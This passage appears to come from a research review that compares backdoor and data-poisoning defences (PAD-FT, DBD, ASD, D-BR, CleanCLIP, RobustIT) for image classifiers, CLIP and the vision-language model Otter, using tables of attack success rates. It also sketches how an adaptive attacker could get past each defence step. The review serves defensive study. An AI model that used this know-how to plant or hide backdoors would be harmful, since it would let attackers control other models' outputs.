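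| Source of the DBD result | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | 5% | 92.3% | 0.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 92.00% | 3.06% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10% | 79.89% | 6.83% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10% | 92.75% | 100% |

The obvious settings do not explain the gap between 6.83% and 100%. Both teams used CIFAR-10, the same poisoning rate and an 18-layer residual network, though Xu and colleagues used a variant with its layers in a different order. Zhu and colleagues got 3.06% with the same poisoning rate and the standard network that Chen and colleagues used.

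Chen and colleagues suggest that the symmetric cross-entropy probably failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Their baseline partly supports this. It is close to the first two stages and had an attack success rate of only 2.60%, so the third stage probably created the backdoor, which could have happened if many poisoned images had kept their labels.

They also tested the symmetric loss as a way of sorting images for their own defence, and it failed for BadNets there too. But that sorting step starts from a backdoored network, which gives a low loss to a triggered cat image labelled "aeroplane". DBD computes the loss after relearning the features, so the test is weak evidence about DBD. It is more relevant to PAD-FT, which computes the same loss on the backdoored network.

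Across these five papers, every attack success rate after DBD is either below 20% or above 90%, except for one all-to-all attack at 75.21%. Xu and colleagues report 7.32% for Blended with 10% poisoning but 99.96% with 5%, although less poisoning should be easier to defend against. This pattern would fit a tipping point like the one in Connor and Emanuele's experiments. A few more poisoned images with the attacker's label might then turn a success into a failure, even if the settings differed little. Nobody has tested this explanation for DBD.

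Xu and colleagues' DBD network also had an unusually low clean accuracy of 79.89%, about 12 points lower than in the other runs, and only 68.87% with 5% poisoning, so it may not have trained properly. Their comparison therefore probably makes DBD look worse than it is on clean images, and neither of the two conflicting results is a good guide to how DBD usually performs against BadNets.

### Growing a clean set from a few images

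*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes ASD, a method that trains a classifier without using every label in the poisoned dataset. The defender must supply ten clean labelled images per class, and ASD initially treats the whole poisoned dataset as unlabelled. During semi-supervised training, it regularly rebuilds the labelled set, keeping the clean images and adding images from the poisoned dataset whose given labels produce the lowest loss. At first it adds the same number from each class, and later it chooses from the whole dataset regardless of class.

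Selecting images with a low loss tends to miss unusual clean ones, such as a cat photographed from an odd angle, because their loss is high, like that of poisoned images. ASD therefore trains a temporary copy of the network for one pass on the entire poisoned dataset with the given labels. The loss drops quickly for poisoned images, because the trigger is easy to learn, and slowly for difficult clean ones. ASD adds the images with the smallest drop to the labelled set and discards the copy.

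Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3% clean accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate, while DBD averaged 91.5% and 17.0%. Almost all of DBD's 17.0% comes from one attack, which uses a different trigger for each image and succeeded 100% of the time. The paper attributes this to DBD's second stage, which trains the last layer on every poisoned label for ten passes. ASD also took about a fifth of DBD's training time. However, ASD had 100 clean images that DBD did not, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

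### Correcting the targets

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when only the targets change. Their defence trains two networks. The first, the Victim, trains on the images it predicts very confidently early in training. These are mostly poisoned, because a trigger is easier to learn than an object. (PAD-FT does the reverse and treats images with confident, matching predictions as clean.) The second, the Beneficiary, trains on the remaining images, with an augmentation that blends the most influential part of each image with another image. It then continues with semi-supervised training on the suspicious images without their labels.

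For each unlabelled image, the Beneficiary averages its predictions over several augmented copies and takes the most probable class as the label. This can mislabel the triggered cat from the start of this section. If the Beneficiary gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.98 on one copy and 0.15 on the flipped one, the average is 0.565, so both copies are labelled "aeroplane".

Zhu and colleagues correct such labels by subtracting the Victim's probabilities and replacing negative results with zero. If the Victim gives the triggered cat 0.99 for "aeroplane", the label shrinks from 1 to 0.01 and has almost no influence on training. If the Victim gives a clean cat only 0.10 for "cat", the correct label shrinks from 1 to 0.90 and remains useful. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where Dynamic is an attack with a different trigger for each image:

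| Training of the Beneficiary | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before semi-supervised training | 0.42% | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% |
| With semi-supervised training | 1.21% | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% |
| With corrected labels for suspicious images | 1.00% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% |

Semi-supervised training almost removed the WaNet backdoor, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the Beneficiary giving triggered images their true classes. For Dynamic, the Beneficiary still gave some triggered images the target class, and correcting the labels reduced the attack success rate from 28.79% to 1.43%. The small changes for BadNets and Blended could be chance. The Dynamic result is good evidence that the targets on poisoned images matter, but the experiment corrected labels rather than comparing original and augmented outputs as targets, which is the comparison needed for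 PAD-FT.

### Unlearning the flagged images

Chen and colleagues' removal method, D-BR, uses the attacker's labels directly. Like PAD-FT, it repairs a network that already has a backdoor. It first uses how much each image's features change under rotation to flag likely poisoned images and pick out likely clean ones. Each round of repair then makes one pass over the flagged images, training the network to assign a lower probability to their given labels, and one ordinary training pass over the clean ones.

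The unlearning loss for a flagged image is $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label. For the triggered cat, it pushes the aeroplane score down by $1-p$, which is only 0.02 at first. The push grows towards 1 as $p$ falls and never stops. A consistency loss with the augmented output as a fixed target starts with a push of 0.83 and stops when $p$ reaches 0.15. Unlearning also doesn't teach the network that the picture shows a cat, so the network has to learn that from the clean images.

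On CIFAR-10, D-BR reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 97.29% to 0.31%, while clean accuracy barely changed (92.46% to 92.42%). Chen and colleagues also ran the method's two parts separately for 20 passes. Unlearning alone removed the backdoor but damaged clean accuracy. Training on the clean images alone preserved accuracy but hardly reduced the attack success rate, even with 10,000 of them, four times as many as PAD-FT uses.

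D-BR depends on flagging the right images. If it flags a clean picture of an aeroplane, the network learns not to recognise aeroplanes. A defence that discards that picture's label instead loses only one training example.

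## The PAD-FT defence and its results

PAD-FT also sorts the poisoned training set before repairing the network, but it looks only for clean images. The defender starts with a finished network that has a backdoor and with the dataset that put it there. She then takes three steps:

1. She runs every training image through the network, computes the symmetric cross-entropy between the prediction and the given label, and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in all.
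2. She uses these images to cap the network's activations, so that no neuron can output an abnormally high value.
3. She freezes everything except the classification layer and fine-tunes that layer on the same 2,500 images, using the weighted sum of the supervised and consistency losses.

Xu and colleagues report results for the network after the second step, which they call PAD, and after the third, which they call PAD-FT. Comparing the two sets of results shows what fine-tuning adds, but does not separate the effect of the consistency loss from that of the supervised loss.

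PAD-FT's main attraction is that the defender needs no trusted images. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that the best repair methods usually rely on a small clean dataset, and that a suitable one is hard to get. PAD-FT's 2,500 images are 5% of the training set, the same number that Wang and colleagues' defender gets from a trusted source on CIFAR-10.

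### Low loss as a sign of a clean image

In the first step, the defender computes the loss with the backdoored network, which produces a low loss for a cat image containing the trigger and labelled "aeroplane". The step would make sense with a network that had no backdoor, because the same image would then produce a high loss.

Symmetric cross-entropy does not help with this. Both of its terms fall as the probability of the given label rises, so it ranks images in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy. With either loss, the defender picks the images whose given labels have the highest predicted probability.

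Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 defence by Li, Lyu and colleagues, treats low loss as a sign of poisoning. It relies on the loss falling faster on poisoned images than on clean ones early in training, as Wu, Chen and colleagues describe in *BackdoorBench*, a test suite for attacks and defences. The defence picks out the images with the lowest loss at that stage and later trains the network to unlearn them. Zhu and colleagues' Victim network relies on the same effect.

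This doesn't quite refute PAD-FT, because the two methods measure the loss at different times. Anti-backdoor learning measures it after a few passes through the data, when the network has learned the patch but not yet the harder cat images. PAD-FT measures it at the end of training, when such a network has usually fitted nearly all its training images. The ranking then depends on small differences, such as 99.99% against 99.9%, and it isn't obvious which group comes first. Chen and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for PAD-FT, because they sorted images by the symmetric loss on a backdoored network and the sorting failed for BadNets.

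*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* offers another reason for doubt. Its method also selects images by their loss, but it starts from 100 trusted images on CIFAR-10, whereas PAD-FT starts from none. With only ten trusted images, one per class, the attack success rate was 99.1% for Blended and 99.7% for WaNet, compared with 1.6% and 1.7% with the full hundred. With ten images, the rate for BadNets was 0%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.6%. That method trains a new network, so the numbers don't transfer to PAD-FT, but they suggest that selection by loss can fail badly without enough trusted images.

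### How many poisoned images could get in

Choosing the same number of images from every class limits how many poisoned images can enter the fine-tuning set. If the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them all as the target class, poisoned images can enter only through the target class. That class supplies 250 of the 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with a hundred classes. So at most 10% of the fine-tuning set is poisoned on CIFAR-10, and at most 1% on CIFAR-100.

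Within the target class the odds are much worse. This is what a random choice would give:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Real target-class images | Poisoned images with that label | Expected number of poisoned images selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 83 of 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 125 of 250 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 500 | 2,500 | 21 of 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 500 | 5,000 | 23 of 25 |

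Selection by loss has to do much better than chance for most of the target-class examples to be real. If it favours poisoned images, the fine-tuning set may contain no real examples of that class. Xu and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images they selected, although they added the triggers themselves and could have counted them. Chen and colleagues do report the precision of both their groups.

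An all-to-all attack would remove the limit, because every class would then contain poisoned images. Xu and colleagues did not test one.

### Capping large activations

The second step resembles part of MM-BD, a defence by Wang, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis that Xu and colleagues also use as a baseline. To detect a backdoor, MM-BD searches, for each class, for the input that gives that class the largest lead over all others. A class with an abnormally large lead is probably the attacker's target. To repair the network, MM-BD caps the activations as low as it can while keeping the outputs on clean images almost unchanged.

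The three-feature network from earlier shows why this can work. A triggered cat has features (2, 0, 1.5) for cat, aeroplane and trigger, and scores 2 for "cat" and 6 for "aeroplane". Suppose no clean image has a trigger feature above 0.2. Capping that feature at 0.2 changes the triggered cat's features to (2, 0, 0.2) and its scores to 2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "aeroplane". The network then classifies it correctly, with no change to the weights.

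A cap therefore works where fine-tuning on clean images is weakest. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, a cap near zero doesn't affect clean images and removes the neuron's effect when the trigger appears. *UNIT* also supports capping, since it found that the neurons most responsible for a backdoor had far larger activations on poisoned images. Capping doesn't help when features are entangled. If a triggered cat has features (0.2, 1.9, 0), none is abnormally high, so a cap that leaves real aeroplanes unchanged also leaves the triggered cat unchanged.

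Poisoned images in the selected set can make this step fail. If each cap were the highest value among the selected images, a single cat image with the trigger would raise the cap on the trigger feature to 1.5, and the attack would still work. A search like MM-BD's uses all the selected images together, so 25 poisoned ones among 2,500 have little influence.

### CIFAR-10: the caps do most of the work

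Xu and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18, a variant of the usual 18-layer network with its layers in a different order, and took the triggers and training settings from BackdoorBench's defaults. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No repair | MM-BD | PAD | PAD-FT |
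|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 92.35% / 89.52% | 85.97% / 11.33% | 85.73% / 12.40% | 82.46% / 8.36% |
| Blended, 5% | 93.76% / 99.31% | 85.13% / 10.09% | 85.09% / 9.55% | 81.09% / 7.44% |
| WaNet, 5% | 91.45% / 99.98% | 85.75% / 13.27% | 86.36% / 13.11% | 86.03% / 10.50% |
| BadNets, 10% | 91.82% / 93.79% | 87.33% / 28.07% | 83.28% / 28.13% | 85.34% / 6.62% |
| Blended, 10% | 93.69% / 99.76% | 84.57% / 29.11% | 82.97% / 28.47% | 83.40% / 6.56% |
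| WaNet, 10% | 90.57% / 96.93% | 84.38% / 20.20% | 84.84% / 20.18% | 86.86% / 8.92% |

Averaged over the six rows, the caps alone reduce the attack success rate from 96.5% to 18.6%, and fine-tuning brings it down to 8.1%. The caps therefore account for about 78 points of the 88-percentage-point drop. Accuracy falls from 92.3% to 84.7% with the caps alone and to 84.2% after fine-tuning, so the caps also account for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

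The benefit of fine-tuning depends on the poisoning rate. At 10%, fine-tuning clearly helps, cutting the mean attack success rate from 25.6% to 7.4% and raising clean accuracy by 1.5 points. At 5%, it cuts the attack success rate by only 2.9 points, from 11.7% to 8.8%, and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The tables give one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs, so the small differences at 5% may be partly due to chance.

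The attack success rates of PAD and MM-BD never differ by more than 1.1 points in this table, as one would expect if both set their caps in much the same way. MM-BD's repair normally uses trusted clean images. If Xu and colleagues ran it that way, their selected images worked about as well as clean ones for setting the caps, and this is probably the best evidence that the first step works. This evidence is indirect, however, because a search over all the images can tolerate some poisoned ones.

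The fall in attack success rate from 25.6% to 7.4% also suggests that the selected set did not contain many poisoned images. If 125 of the 250 target-class images had carried the trigger, both losses would have strengthened the link between the trigger and the target class. Still, fine-tuning on a cleaner set might have reduced the attack success rate further, and only a count of the poisoned images could show how clean the set was.

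### Is 8% a complete repair?

Xu and colleagues' averages on CIFAR-10 are close to 10%, which is the floor when the tester also stamps the trigger on real target-class images, so the backdoor might be gone.

The CIFAR-100 results make it far more likely that the attack tests left out images of the target class than that they included them. One attack success rate was 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images of each class, so if the target class had been included, the network would have recognised at most one of its 100 images with the trigger on, despite a clean accuracy of 67.36%.

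On that assumption, the floor on CIFAR-10 is much lower, because a network that misclassifies 15.8% of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes puts only about 1.8% of images from other classes into any one class. PAD-FT's average is more than four times as high. Either the trigger still works on roughly 6% of images, or the repaired network over-predicts the target class with or without a trigger. Xu and colleagues do not report the share of trigger-free images that the network puts in the target class, which would distinguish between these explanations.

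### CIFAR-100: accuracy lost for almost nothing

On CIFAR-100 the caps leave fine-tuning nothing useful to do:

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | No repair | MM-BD | PAD | PAD-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 69.65% / 69.32% | 62.99% / 0.21% | 66.84% / 0.17% | 60.08% / 0.12% |
| Blended, 5% | 70.32% / 98.72% | 63.79% / 0.05% | 67.36% / 0.01% | 63.00% / 0.12% |
| WaNet, 5% | 71.94% / 99.94% | 62.93% / 0.39% | 65.93% / 0.12% | 62.78% / 0.07% |
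| BadNets, 10% | 67.19% / 85.95% | 59.88% / 0.15% | 62.03% / 0.21% | 57.03% / 0.14% |
| Blended, 10% | 69.43% / 99.44% | 60.05% / 0.45% | 62.90% / 0.44% | 50.56% / 0.29% |
| WaNet, 10% | 71.10% / 100.00% | 58.30% / 0.70% | 62.36% / 0.69% | 54.94% / 0.47% |

PAD already has an attack success rate below 1% in every row, with a mean of 0.27%. Fine-tuning lowers the mean to 0.20% but also reduces clean accuracy from 64.6% to 58.1%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is about 650 more mistakes on clean images and about seven fewer successful attacks. In the worst case, Blended at 10%, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by more than 12 points.

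The most likely cause is too little data. With 512 features, the classification layer has 51,200 weights on CIFAR-100, ten times as many as on CIFAR-10, but it is trained on only 25 images per class instead of 250. These are also the easiest images in each class, so the layer learns little from them about difficult ones. The consistency loss may also contribute, but there is no run without it to compare against.

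PAD's clean accuracy averages 3.2 points higher than MM-BD's at about the same attack success rate, partly because of the selection. So the easiest training images were at least good enough for setting the caps, even where almost all images chosen at random for the target class would have been poisoned.

A defender could not easily know to stop after the second step. She doesn't have the trigger, so she can't measure the attack success rate, and she has no trusted images for measuring clean accuracy. Her training images are a poor substitute, since the network has already learned them.

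These attack success rates are also slightly suspicious because they are so low. The network with the 0.01% rate misclassifies about a third of clean images. If its ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, they alone would put about 33 images in the target class, but only one landed there. The target class may simply be hard to confuse with others. Or the caps may have made the network less likely to predict that class, which would lower clean accuracy over the hundred classes by at most one point and so barely show in the average. Accuracy on the target class alone would settle this too.

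### The number of selected images

Xu and colleagues varied one setting, the size of the selected set, from 1,000 to 6,000 images, and only for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. As the set grew, clean accuracy first rose and then fell, while the attack success rate first fell and then rose. With 4,000 images, clean accuracy was 82.02% and the attack success rate was 10.96%. The main experiment, with 2,500 images, had given 85.34% and 6.62%.

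They attribute the first part to the larger amount of clean data and the later decline, likely, to poisoned images entering the set. This is plausible, since more clean images should not lower accuracy by three points and poisoned ones would explain both changes. If so, the loss ranks clean images ahead of poisoned ones to some extent, contrary to what anti-backdoor learning would suggest. But a larger set also contains harder images, which changes both the caps and the fine-tuning, so the trend cannot replace a count of the poisoned images in the set.

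The best size probably depends on the attack and the poisoning rate, and the defender knows neither. She also can't find it by repeating this experiment, because she doesn't have the trigger.

### What a control run might have shown

Xu and colleagues didn't compare PAD-FT with the same procedure without the consistency loss, which is the comparison that matters most for assessing that loss. Results from other papers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning would have done well in the same conditions. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) reports a run of ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning that lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 9.7%, and clean accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.5%. PAD-FT reached a slightly lower attack success rate, 6.62%, but its clean accuracy was 85.34%.

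The last-layer tuning by Min and colleagues is closer to PAD-FT's third step. Using only the supervised loss, it kept attack success below 5% for patch and overlay triggers at 10% poisoning and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At the same poisoning rate, PAD-FT left attack success above 6% for both BadNets and Blended, and accuracy fell by 6.5 and 10.3 points respectively. Defenders in these other experiments had the advantage of trusted images, and the networks and training settings differed. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, warn that differences in how researchers test defences make fair comparison difficult. Even so, the consistency loss isn't needed to explain PAD-FT's results.

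Xu and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 5%, although last-layer tuning removed none of Min and colleagues' four backdoors at 1%. The caps might also be less effective at 1%, because the features are more likely to be entangled.

Xu and colleagues also did not compare different augmentations or test brightness, contrast and flips separately. Only the flip is likely to disturb a patch, and it may have had little effect if BackdoorBench's default training includes random flips. In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) compare augmentations for their own fine-tuning defence, which normally uses MixUp to blend pairs of images and their labels.

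Xu and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows the defence. She could target any of the three steps. She could choose poisoned images that the network classifies very easily, so that they have the lowest loss in the target class and the defender selects them. If she controls training, she could get past the caps by training the backdoor to keep activations in the normal range. She could also use a symmetric trigger, which would survive the flip. *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (2024), which also gives the defender no clean images, tests eight attacks on four datasets, and three of the eight are adapted to its defence. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) covers twelve attacks on convolutional networks and vision transformers, including backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network.

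## Experiments that switch the consistency loss on and off

Xu and colleagues never ran PAD-FT without its consistency loss, but two studies of models that combine images with text compared training with and without a similar loss. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) used one to repair a backdoored model with clean data. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used one to stop a backdoor from forming during training on poisoned data. Adding the loss sharply reduced attack success in both studies. However, neither model is an ordinary classifier, and some of the differences matter a great deal for PAD-FT.

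### CleanCLIP, one loss at a time

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify pictures, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's. The caption vectors serve as the weights $w$ in a classification layer, although CLIP has never trained on class labels.

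Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on about 3 million captioned pictures and put a trigger on 1,500 of them. For BadNets, Blended and WaNet, they replaced the captions with ones about bananas. For the label-consistent attack, they put a patch on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. They then fine-tuned all layers of both encoders on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs.

CleanCLIP adds a matching loss to the usual caption loss. If $v_j$ is the vector of image $j$ in a batch of $N$ images, and $\tilde v_j$ is the vector of its augmented copy, the image part of the matching loss averages

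$$-\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\langle v_j, \tilde v_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

over the batch. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when each image is much closer to its own copy than to the copies of the other images. A second part does the same for captions and reworded captions. The image augmentation is AutoAugment, a set of strong distortions that goes well beyond PAD-FT's flips and changes of brightness or contrast.

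Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Attack | No fine-tuning | Caption loss only | Matching loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.06% / 99.94% | 18.49% / 99.8% | 13.05% / 0.9% | 18.10% / 10.46% |
| Blended | 18.33% / 99.45% | 17.83% / 99.0% | 11.09% / 0.5% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
| WaNet | 18.83% / 99.17% | 17.87% / 98.0% | 12.79% / 0.02% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
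| Label-consistent | 19.33% / 83.58% | 18.43% / 70.12% | 13.43% / 0.9% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

(Accuracy is low because the test has 1,000 classes and 3 million pairs is little data for CLIP.)

Comparing fine-tuning with and without the matching loss gives strong evidence that this loss mattered here. With the caption loss alone, three of the four backdoors remained almost as effective as before. Adding the matching loss cut the success rates of all four to about 11% or less and barely reduced accuracy.

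The results for the matching loss alone are less impressive than they look. This loss never compares a picture with a caption, so nothing keeps the two encoders aligned, and the link between the trigger and "banana" can fade along with all the others. Clean accuracy fell by roughly a third. An ordinary classifier has no second encoder to drift out of alignment with.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the weight of the matching loss from 0.5 to 8 for the Blended attack, with the weight of the caption loss fixed at 1. The attack success rate fell steadily as the weight rose, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In a more heavily poisoned model (1,500 poisoned images in 500,000), raising the weight from 1 to 8 lowered the success rate of the BadNets attack from 24.6% to 14%.

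The amount of clean data also mattered, at least for patch triggers. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, BadNets still succeeded 53% of the time and the label-consistent attack 27.52%, while WaNet stayed below 1%. PAD-FT has even less clean data, with 2,500 images. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Bansal and colleagues report both 9.8% and 7.2% for Blended under what seem to be the same settings.

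### Distances between clean and triggered images

The matching loss also changed the image features. Bansal and colleagues added the Blended trigger to 500 ImageNet images and measured the distance between each image's features with and without the trigger as $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two feature vectors. This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they are perpendicular.

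| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.4 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on class labels | 0.71 |

In the poisoned model, adding the trigger to an image turned its vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction. After fine-tuning with CleanCLIP, the trigger moved the vector only slightly more than it did in a model without a backdoor. The fine-tuning images were all clean, so CleanCLIP weakened the trigger's effect indirectly, through the layers that clean and triggered images share.

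The last row shows that the distances are an imperfect guide to how thoroughly a method removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning on labels left a larger distance than CleanCLIP did, yet it removed the backdoor more thoroughly.

### The runs closest to a plain classifier

In two further experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the image encoder without the text encoder. In the first, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classification layer on clean ImageNet images. The attack success rate was 89.81% with the BadNets encoder and 3.73% with the same encoder after CleanCLIP, while clean accuracy stayed at 40%.

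So the matching loss had removed most of the trigger's effect from the features, and the improvement did not depend on captions. PAD-FT can't get this benefit because it freezes the features. The 89.81% shows that a new last layer achieves little on its own when the features still carry the backdoor.

This result also counts against the idea that a new last layer removes any trigger whose pictures form their own cluster. The triggered pictures formed a separate cluster, at an average distance of 1.5 from real bananas, yet a layer trained on clean pictures still classified them as bananas. Perhaps the triggered vectors pointed slightly towards bananas and away from the other 999 classes, which would be enough to produce that classification.

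In the second experiment, they trained the whole image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures with ordinary cross-entropy and no matching loss. The attack success rate fell to 0% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and to 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. With just 5,000 pictures, it was 0% for all four attacks, but clean accuracy was below 13%.

In the setting most like an ordinary classifier, fine-tuning worked without any consistency loss. This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who trained all layers of a CIFAR-10 network and found that the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.83% of the time. The most likely reason is that their network started with a low loss. CLIP's encoder had never trained on ImageNet labels, and if its classification layer started from random weights, as is usual, the loss was high and the features had to change a lot. The CLIP fine-tuning also used ten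 times the learning rate that Bansal and colleagues used for CleanCLIP, so the comparison doesn't show that labels work better than matching.

### The same loss during poisoned training

Bansal and colleagues then used both losses from the start when training CLIP on the poisoned data. The attack success rate was 90.72% for BadNets, 99.16% for Blended and 88.42% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack failed, at 0.01%.

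The matching loss barely penalises a backdoor that survives the augmentation, which helps to explain the failures. Suppose a picture with the trigger and its augmented copy both land in the trigger's cluster, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the picture has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the copies of the other 127 images in the batch. With $\tau = 0.07$, the formula gives a matching loss of $\ln(1 + 127e^{-10}) \approx 0.006$ for this picture.

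The loss pushes different pictures apart, so it would penalise the cluster if several triggered pictures were in the same batch. But with 1,500 poisoned pictures in 3 million, a batch of 128 contains an average of 0.064 of them, and only about one batch in 500 contains two.

AutoAugment also does not reliably disable these triggers. The BadNets patch in these experiments appears at a random position in each image, so the network has to detect it anywhere, and shifting or flipping the image has little effect on detection.

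Bansal and colleagues don't explain why the label-consistent attack was the exception. When a picture of a banana has a trigger patch and a correct caption, the network can use either the banana or the patch to match the caption. The matching loss may make it rely on the banana, whose appearance survives more of the distortions than the patch does. When a picture of a dog has a caption about bananas, the network can use only the patch.

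Training with the matching loss from the start may also make a backdoor harder to remove. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 3 million and 6 million pairs, some with the caption loss alone and some with both losses, and then applied CleanCLIP. It removed the backdoor from the models trained with the caption loss alone, even when a few poisoned pairs remained in the fine-tuning data. In the models trained with both losses, it failed to remove the backdoor without significantly reducing accuracy, despite extensive tuning of its settings.

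A simple explanation is that a model already trained to match augmented copies has a low consistency loss when the repair begins, so the loss hardly changes the weights. Ordinary classifiers usually train on augmented images, which teaches much the same invariance. If this explanation is right, the loss should help less with mild, common augmentations, such as those PAD-FT uses, than CleanCLIP's main results suggest.

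### RobustIT: a consistency loss that worked on poisoned data

Xun and colleagues apply their method, RobustIT, to Otter, a model that responds in text to instructions about images. Training changes only an adapter, a small network that passes image features to the language model, and the layers that convert words to vectors and back. The image encoder and the rest of the language model stay frozen. The attacker poisons 1% of the training examples so that a trigger makes the model give a response the attacker chose.

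The model has no backdoor at the start, so RobustIT tries to prevent one, whereas PAD-FT tries to remove one. Its consistency loss is a squared distance:

$$\|H(x) - H(A^v(x))\|_2^2 + \|E(t) - E(A^t(t))\|_2^2$$

Here $H(x)$ is the adapter's output for image $x$, and $A^v$ applies colour jitter and horizontal flips, similar to PAD-FT's augmentations. $E(t)$ is the representation of the instruction $t$, and $A^t$ drops random words or replaces them with synonyms. RobustIT also switches off some of the adapter's channels, choosing them by how strongly they respond.

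Xun and colleagues tested the two components separately. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same picture, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Attack success rate | CIDEr | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.92% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| Channels switched off | 7.96% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| Consistency loss | 3.28% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

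On its own, the consistency loss cut attack success by almost 79 points and added about 153 seconds, or 13%. The lower CIDEr score, 67.1 rather than 69.2, may be due to chance, because CIDEr varied much more when Xun and colleagues changed the weight of the consistency loss in the full method. It was 66.0 at a weight of 1, 74.4 at 2 and 66.1 at 3.

The undefended baseline is also in doubt. The 81.92% is for VLTrojan, an attack designed for models of this kind, on MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs. The paper's main results give 99.1% for the same attack and dataset, also without a defence. Xun and colleagues don't explain the difference. The baselines' caption scores also differ slightly (20.5 and 20.7 on BLEU-4, which counts matching word sequences), so the figures probably come from different training runs or test samples. The 17-point gap is too small to explain the fall to 3.28%,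 but it makes the ranking of results near 1% meaningless.

RobustIT chooses which channels to switch off from a running average of their activity, and a momentum $\beta$ sets how slowly that average changes. The run with only this component scores almost exactly the same as a run with $\beta = 1$. At that value, the average never changes under the paper's update formula, so the choice of channels would ignore their activity during training. If an arbitrary choice was enough to reduce attack success from 82% to 8%, this backdoor is easy to disrupt, and the 3.28% is weaker evidence for consistency than it first appears.

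### Why the results on poisoned data differ

A similar defence failed against three of four attacks in CLIP but worked in Otter. The poisoning rate is unlikely to explain this, because a higher rate would be expected to make the defence harder, and the rate was 1% in Otter and 0.05% in CLIP. Several other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

CLIP was trained from scratch for 64 passes through the data, and every layer could change, so it could learn to detect the trigger despite AutoAugment. Otter's image encoder was frozen and had learned its features from other data. The adapter trained for only three passes and could use only the information already in those features.

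The losses also differ in how they treat vectors that are already similar. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, CLIP's matching loss was close to zero in the calculation above. The squared distance between the same two unit vectors is still 0.2, so minimising it would keep moving them closer. RobustIT's loss can also fall if the adapter shrinks all its outputs, which would weaken the trigger and everything else in the picture. However, the captions stayed nearly as good, so shrinking is unlikely to be the main effect.

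RobustIT perturbs the words of the instruction as well as the picture, and VLTrojan can use triggers in both. Dropping or replacing a word may disable a text trigger more easily than a flip disables a visual one. Xun and colleagues don't separate the image and text halves of the loss in their ablation, so it doesn't show how much of the 79 points came from images. Only that part is relevant to an ordinary image classifier, which reads no text.

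RobustIT also doesn't contradict the earlier argument that consistency can strengthen a backdoor, because that argument concerned a network that already has one. Otter starts without a confident, wrong output to use as a target, and its loss changes the outputs for both versions of the image.

### Striped triggers

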